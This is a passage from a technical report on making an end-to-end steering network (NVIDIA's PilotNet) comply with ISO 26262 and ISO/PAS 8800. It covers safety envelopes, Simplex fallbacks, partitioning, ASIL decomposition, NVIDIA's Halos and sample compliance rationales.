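| Distilled decision tree | Restricted size | Imitation weighted by consequences | None on Pong, but the tree was large | None from camera images |

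Only the concept layer has been used in a planner for general driving in a full-sized autonomous car. That planner received objects from a separate perception system, and its real-world tests were on a closed course or private lot with a safety driver. Neural circuit policies have also steered a real car from camera images, but only for lane keeping, the same task as PilotNet. Feifel's detector worked on realistic street scenes but did not control a car.

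None of these tests covers a large network that maps camera images to a path in city traffic. Developers of such a network could most easily start by adding a concept layer to the planner, as Kenny and colleagues did, because this doesn't require retraining the earlier layers. They should leave no connections that bypass the layer, report how accurately it predicts each concept, and check how the plan changes when they replace the predicted concepts with true ones.

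## Containing and justifying a network that stays monolithic

Some developers will keep a monolithic network because the redesigns reduce performance too much or make only part of the network readable. They can still add a small, reviewable component outside the network to limit what it does to the car. They also have to justify the result to an assessor, since the trained layers still don't meet Table 3.

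Salay and Czarnecki suggest "wrapping" a learned component in this way when developers can't assure its safety directly, or can't do so at a reasonable cost. According to Salay and colleagues, the 2011 edition of Part 6 highly recommended similar measures for ordinary software, with graceful degradation at ASIL C and D and independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D.

### Limiting the steering with a safety envelope

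In a safety envelope, a separate programmed component enforces the safety requirement, and the network can take any action within those limits. This works if developers can replace the safety requirement with a stricter one that they can specify completely. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a planner that uses a pedestrian classifier to avoid collisions. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but a car that avoids every object also avoids pedestrians, so a programmed object detector can take over the safety requirement. The car then drives more cautiously than it needs to and may, for example, brake for a cardboard box.

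The simplest envelope for PilotNet limits sideways acceleration. If $v$ is the speed and $\kappa=1/r$ is the network's steering command, the checker enforces

$$|\kappa|\le\frac{a_{\max}}{v^2}.$$

At 30 m/s, with a limit of 3 m/s², the tightest permitted turn has a radius of 300 metres. The checker needs the car's speed but no camera. It makes two comparisons, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3, and reviewers can inspect all of it.

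Limiting lateral acceleration to 3 m/s² prevents a violent swerve but doesn't keep the car in its lane. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres of room on each side. At 3 m/s², it crosses the line in less than 0.8 seconds. A limit of 0.5 m/s² would give the driver 1.9 seconds to react, but at 30 m/s the car could no longer follow a bend with a radius below 1,800 metres.

A better envelope uses the car's position in the lane. Suppose the car is $y$ metres left of the centre and drifting left at $u$ metres per second, on a road with curvature $\kappa_r$. After $t$ seconds, its distance from the centre will be roughly

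$$y+ut+\tfrac{1}{2}v^2(\kappa-\kappa_r)t^2.$$

The checker permits only commands that keep this distance below, say, 0.7 metres on either side. On a straight road at 20 metres per second, with the car 0.1 metres left of the centre and not drifting, a checker that forecasts one second ahead permits any command between −0.004 and 0.003 per metre. If PilotNet's command falls outside this range, the checker replaces it with the nearest permitted value.

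The formula is still easy to review, but the checker now needs the lane's position as an input. If another neural network supplies that position, part of the original problem also applies to the checker.

### Replacing the network's output with the Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has a main component and a simpler, verified fallback that takes over when the main component's confidence is low. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, a network detects pedestrians, and the fallback treats any object less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. That rule would make the car far too cautious if it applied all the time, but it's acceptable for the few objects for which the network's confidence is low.

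PilotNet outputs a steering command with no confidence value, so developers would have to add one. They could run each image through the network several times with dropout on, as Henriksson suggests for testing, and treat widely varying commands as a sign of low confidence. Or they could compare the command for each image with the command for its mirror image, which should be roughly the opposite. Salay and Czarnecki recommend checking partial specifications like this one while the car is driving. The extra computation is trivial for a network of PilotNet's size.

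Both signals come from the network itself, which can report high confidence when it is wrong. If the network makes a dangerous error in one situation out of 10,000 and reports low confidence for 90% of those errors, one dangerous error in 100,000 situations still reaches the steering. An envelope doesn't have this weakness, because it checks every command regardless of the network's confidence.

The fallback also has to steer. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 400 metres. If the fallback sets the steering command to zero, the car moves 1.1 metres sideways in the first second, which is enough to cross the line. Salay and Czarnecki describe another pattern, in which a monitor switches the function off and puts the system in a safe state. For steering, this only works if someone or something else can take over almost immediately.

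Developers sometimes propose running several networks and combining their outputs. Salay and Czarnecki include such ensembles among their patterns, but their example is a classifier, for which the networks can vote. Averaging steering commands can be dangerous because, if one network steers left around a barrier and another steers right, the average command drives the car into it.

### Conditions on the checker

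The checker itself has to meet Table 3 at the ASIL of the requirement it enforces. This is easy for the comparisons above but much harder for a learned lane detector. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't remove the difficulty, because it covers AI used as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the function.

The checker also mustn't rely on the same perception as the network. If low sun hides the lane markings from the only camera, PilotNet may steer the wrong way, and the checker may approve the command because its own lane position is equally wrong. Ansys gives the standard's definition of dependent failures as those whose joint probability isn't the product of their separate probabilities. A shared camera can cause such failures, as can a shared power supply, clock, calibration file or set of training images. A monitor that reads PilotNet's own feature maps isn't independent of the network.

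For lane keeping on motorways, the checker could get the lane position from a detailed map, satellite positioning and motion sensors. These sources can also fail, for instance in a long tunnel or where roadworks have moved the lanes, but low sun doesn't affect them.

False alarms are another constraint. PilotNet processes 108,000 images an hour, so a checker that wrongly intervenes on one image in 100,000 does so about once an hour. Drivers would soon lose patience with that, and an unnecessary correction can itself be dangerous.

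### Partitioning under clause 7.4.9

The checker usually runs on the same computer as the network. Clause 7.4.9 applies when developers use software partitions to keep one component's faults from interfering with another. It has four rules:

- Partitions must share resources, such as memory and processor time, in a way that prevents interference.
- At ASIL D, hardware features such as a memory protection unit, or equivalent means, must support the partitioning.
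- Developers must build the software that enforces the partitions to the highest ASIL of any partition.
- Developers must show during integration and verification that the partitioning works.

Suppose the steering checker runs every 10 milliseconds. If PilotNet's inference code overruns and occupies the processor, the checker may not run on time, and an unchecked command could reach the steering. A partition with reserved processor time prevents this. A fault in a graphics driver is harder to contain if the driver has full access to the hardware. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, software with such access poses a higher risk and may need to be developed to the required ASIL.

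Hypervisors, which divide one computer into several virtual ones, are a common way to build partitions. All About Circuits describes a robotics version of NVIDIA's Halos operating system that uses a hypervisor to separate safety-critical functions from general AI workloads.

Partitioning protects the checker from the network, but it doesn't stop a bad steering command. A command to swerve can pass through the correct interface at the correct time without breaking any of the four rules, so the envelope has to catch it.

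### Splitting an ASIL requirement

Developers can also divide a safety requirement between the network and the checker, so that the network can be developed with less rigour. The standard calls this ASIL decomposition, and clause 5 of Part 9 in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) sets the rules. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two levels must add up to the original. The original level goes in brackets, so "B(D)" means ASIL B derived from an ASIL D requirement.

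| Network | Checker | What Table 3 means for the network |
|---|---|---|
| QM(D) | D(D) | It doesn't apply |
| A(D) | C(D) | Hierarchy and restricted size are highly recommended, and cohesion and loose coupling are recommended |
| B(D) | B(D) | Hierarchy, restricted size, cohesion and loose coupling are all highly recommended |

Only the first split really helps PilotNet. Hierarchy and restricted size are highly recommended at every ASIL, so two networks at ASIL B would both have the original problem.

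The split is valid only if the two parts are sufficiently independent and each could satisfy the original requirement alone. The acceleration limiter can satisfy "the steering must not cause more than 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration", so the developer can split that requirement. It can't satisfy "the car must stay in its lane", for which the developer needs the second checker and its independent source of lane positions, both developed to ASIL D.

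A network rated QM can still cause accidents. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Qualcomm, describes a hands-off driving system that mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway next to it. The system offers to steer, the driver lets go of the wheel, and the car leaves its lane. The hazard analysis grades this S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. ISO 21448 still requires a closer look at the remaining risk, because both severity and controllability are above zero.

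That component was QM from the start rather than through a split, but the same reasoning applies to PilotNet at QM(D). The split removes the requirements of Table 3. The developer still has to show under ISO 21448 that the network steers well enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 remains relevant as long as the network contributes to the risk.

Abbaspour and colleagues also show why developers should write such targets with care. They require their motorway detector to be right at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs a second, the detector would produce 180,000 outputs in ten hours, so the first limit alone would allow 1,800 errors, while the second allows only one.

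### NVIDIA's Halos

NVIDIA now surrounds its end-to-end driving models with other software as part of Halos, its safety system for autonomous vehicles, which covers chips, operating system, driving software and testing. A diagram in a product brief from NVIDIA (2025) shows an end-to-end model proposing a plan while a modular stack, with separate perception, prediction and planning, produces a fallback plan. Safety guardrails and signals for anomalies and uncertainty determine whether the car follows the validated end-to-end plan or the fallback.

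This closely resembles the Simplex architecture. Halos also has elements of a safety envelope. An NVIDIA post from June 2026, republished by Self Driving Cars 360, describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions designed to stay within defined bounds. They include automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning.

According to NVIDIA, the software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA follows this design, with an end-to-end stack for core driving and a parallel classical stack that adds redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV page places Alpamayo in the end-to-end stack and describes the classical one as a safety-certified perception and planning stack.

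An assessor should check what each certificate covers. According to the brief, the testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified version 6.0 of the DriveOS operating system to ASIL D, along with NVIDIA's development process. That is good evidence for the platform and its partitions, but it doesn't show that Alpamayo steers correctly or that the fallback plan is safe.

The assessor should also check whether the two stacks are independent. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the checks on Alpamayo as independent, but a modular stack also needs perception, and modern perception mostly consists of neural networks. The assessor should ask which sensors the two stacks share, whether their networks were trained on the same recordings, and how often both were wrong in the same scene. The last question matters most, because the fallback can't correct a mistake that it shares.

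### What the table-reading rule permits

Containment reduces what the developer has to prove about the network, but the developer still has to explain how the design complies with Part 6. Since all nine entries in Table 3 are alternatives, the relevant rule is in clause 4.3 of Part 6 in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which states that "an appropriate combination of methods shall be applied in accordance with the ASIL indicated".

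ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A developer *shall* apply an appropriate combination of methods but only *should* prefer the higher-rated ones, so leaving out a highly recommended entry is not automatically a violation. The clause even allows a single method if the rationale is good enough.

The rationale has to show that the selection "complies with the corresponding requirement", which for Table 3 is clause 7.4.3. Meeting three of the nine entries does not by itself show compliance, so the developer has to explain how the chosen methods make the design comprehensible, modular, verifiable and so on.

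The system around PilotNet can meet that test by putting pre-processing, the network, the checker and motor control in separate components. The trained layers fail it because no combination of methods in this case makes them comprehensible or modular. The checker limits the consequences of a bad command but doesn't make the layers easier to understand.

For the trained layers, the developer needs clause 4.2, which allows a departure from a requirement in two cases. Either the developer tailors the safety activities under Part 2 and shows that the requirement doesn't apply, or the developer has an evaluated rationale that the non-compliance is acceptable. The first is hard to argue for a network that performs the main function, unless a valid ASIL decomposition has reduced the network to QM, in which case the lower level applies under clause 4.4.

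### Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 and the choice of model

Part 6 does not require developers to justify training a network instead of writing a program. Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 fills this gap by covering the selection of AI technologies, along with architectural and development measures. Architectural measures change what runs in the car, for example by adding an envelope, while development measures change how the team makes the network, for example by collecting more images of worn lane markings.

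The clause also covers refining the architecture and the development process, which fits the specification's iterative approach to reducing risk. If tests show that PilotNet steers badly at motorway exits, the developer can return to this step and choose another measure. Clause 10 gives examples of measures, and the informative Annex G has about 15 more pages on them. ISO explains in the introduction that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the product or process. The specification focuses on helping each project build its own assurance argument, so to comply, a developer who picks a measure from the annex must also argue that it is sufficient.

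Companies have little established practice to copy. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) reports twelve interviews with industry professionals and researchers, followed by six more to evaluate its proposals. Some individuals knew ISO/PAS 8800, but companies largely lacked formal frameworks for conforming to it. According to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, ISO started a technical report on that topic in June 2026, which may provide more examples.

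Salay and Czarnecki propose a stricter rule, that developers should choose the most interpretable model that can do the job. This resembles clause 5.4.2 of Part 6, under which developers selecting a programming language must consider whether it has a comprehensible definition and supports modularity, abstraction and encapsulation.

To apply the rule, a developer first has to define "the job", for example as fewer than one lane departure in 10,000 kilometres of simulated motorway driving. The developer then tests candidates from most to least interpretable, perhaps the three-module design, then a concept bottleneck, then PilotNet. If the three-module design meets the target, the rule excludes PilotNet, even if PilotNet drives slightly better. The developer has to set the target before testing, because otherwise they could make it slightly stricter than what the more interpretable designs achieved.

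NVIDIA's original paper made no such comparison, so a developer who wants to use PilotNet today would have to make it.

The rule has a drawback if the opaque model is much safer. If a readable design meets the target with one lane departure per 12,000 kilometres and PilotNet has one per 100,000, choosing the readable design because it is easier to review would be hard to defend. The target should therefore reflect the safety that developers can reasonably achieve, not just the minimum they can get approved.

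### A compliance table for PilotNet

The table below is for a car in which PilotNet keeps the lane on motorways while a driver supervises, with the lane-position envelope as an independent checker. It covers the five principles about dividing up a function, because the partitioning and the operating system can address the other four.

| Principle | What is met | What is not met | Evidence | Compensating measure | Remaining gap |
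|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical structure | Pre-processing, network, checker and motor control are separate components | The trained layers have no hierarchy of functions | Architecture diagram, with requirements traced to each component | Driving tests for each type of road and weather | Engineers can't trace a steering error to one part of the network |
| Restricted size and complexity | No function in the inference code has a complexity above 8 | Nobody can review the purpose of 252,219 parameters | Code metrics and the signs in Note 2 to Table 3 | A checker small enough to inspect in full | Behaviour on untested images is unknown |
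| Restricted interfaces | One image goes in and one number comes out | 1,152 unnamed values pass from the convolutional layers to the rest | Interface specification and data flow analysis | Range check on every steering command | The command has no reliable confidence value |
| Strong cohesion | The whole network serves lane keeping | Finding the lane and choosing a command are not separate | Tests that disable filters or edit the image | Inspections with planted faults | Training to fix one kind of bend may change the steering on others |
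| Loose coupling | Engineers can replace the network without changing the checker | They can't replace any part inside the network | A trial with a second network behind the same interface | Frozen weights, and a full retest after each retraining | Findings about the inside may lapse with every release |

Some of this evidence exists for PilotNet, such as the test in which NVIDIA's engineers shifted the highlighted parts of the image. A developer would have to produce most of the rest, including all the evidence about the checker.

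The last column is the most useful for an assessor. Four of its five entries are gaps in what people can find out about the network. The checker makes these gaps tolerable by limiting the effect of an undiscovered fault, but it doesn't close any of them. If the checker shares a weakness with PilotNet, all five gaps become serious again.

### A weak rationale and a sound one

A weak rationale for this car might read:

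> The entries in Table 3 are alternatives. PilotNet has restricted interfaces, which are highly recommended at ASIL D, and its code has low cyclomatic complexity. It also drove 98% of a typical trip without intervention. The design therefore complies.

Every statement before the conclusion is roughly true, but the developer has picked the entries that PilotNet passes and ignored the requirement behind them. The complexity figure describes only the inference code. Even a result much better than 98% would be evidence of performance, not of a comprehensible design.

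A sound rationale takes more work. The test results in this one are invented:

> PilotNet steers on mapped motorways at up to 30 metres per second while a driver supervises. Its trained layers are neither comprehensible nor modular, so the developer claims under clause 4.2 that their non-compliance with clause 7.4.3 is acceptable. A separate checker keeps the car in its lane and meets all nine principles of Table 3 at ASIL D. It locates the lane with a map, satellite positioning and motion sensors, without a camera. In simulation, it stopped all 3,000 dangerous steering commands that testers injected, across every road type and weather condition in scope. Unreported roadworks can make the map wrong, so the developer has assessed this risk under ISO 21448 and requires the driver to keep both hands on the wheel. The developer must reassess this rationale if the weights, the map supplier or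 the permitted roads change.

This version states what PilotNet fails to meet, uses the right clause for it, and gives an assessor specific things to test. The assessor might still reject it, for example because drivers can't react quickly enough to a wrong map.

The paragraph on roadworks describes what safety engineers call a defeater, a reason why the argument might be wrong. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, make defeaters an explicit part of an assurance argument for end-to-end driving. The developer has to answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The team, which includes an engineer from the driving-software company Wayve, looks for defeaters at every stage from requirements to after release. For PilotNet, this could reveal that the map and the training images came from the same survey cars,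 which would make the checker less independent than it seems.

### Should the standard discourage end-to-end networks?

In 2017, Salay and colleagues advised the people who write ISO 26262 not to encourage end-to-end machine learning, but did not call for a ban. They objected to letting training determine the architecture. They accepted that perception may require machine learning, and wanted the standard to relax its demand for complete specifications there.

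The opposing view is that structure is a means to safety, so other evidence can replace it. The standard partly supports this, since the purpose of clause 7.4.3 is to avoid systematic faults and clause 4.3 allows methods that Table 3 doesn't list. Chen and colleagues add the practical reason that validated standards for technology as new as end-to-end systems don't exist yet. They therefore consider it difficult to justify such a system by standards alone, and build a case from claims and evidence instead.

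Testing alone is unlikely to provide enough evidence to make up for the missing modular structure. For random hardware failures at ASIL D, the standard's target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The standard sets no such target for software, but if a developer applied the hardware target to PilotNet, they would need about 300 million hours of driving without a dangerous failure to be 95% confident of meeting it. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take 34 years, and the count would restart after each retraining.

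Containment reduces the required test time. If the checker misses at most one in 1,000 of PilotNet's dangerous commands, PilotNet is allowed to produce one every 100,000 hours. Confirming that rate takes about 300,000 hours of testing, or less than two weeks for the same fleet. To confirm the checker's miss rate, testers can inject about 3,000 dangerous commands in simulation, and the checker must catch all of them.

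These numbers depend on the injected commands resembling real ones and occurring in the same conditions. If PilotNet mostly fails in roadworks, and the checker also fails there, 3,000 successes on ordinary roads are no help. Testers should therefore inject many of the commands in the situations where PilotNet is weakest.

Salay and Czarnecki are more cautious about fault tolerance. They regard verification and testing as the core of safety assurance, and say fault tolerance helps compensate for faulty components. Their caution is fair when a developer adds a checker and then stops examining the network. It is less applicable if developers can fully verify the checker and the checker alone can satisfy the safety requirement.

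The argument for replacing structure with other evidence is reasonable for PilotNet on motorways, where staying in the lane covers much of what the steering has to do. It is weaker in a city, because a car may have to cross the lane marking to pass a cyclist, and an envelope based on lane position would sometimes forbid the safe manoeuvre. A suitable checker has to detect the cyclist and oncoming cars, predict where they will go and judge whether there is room. Such a checker is most of a modular driving system, much like the fallback stack in Halos, so the developer has to build the components that end-to-end training was meant to make unnecessary.
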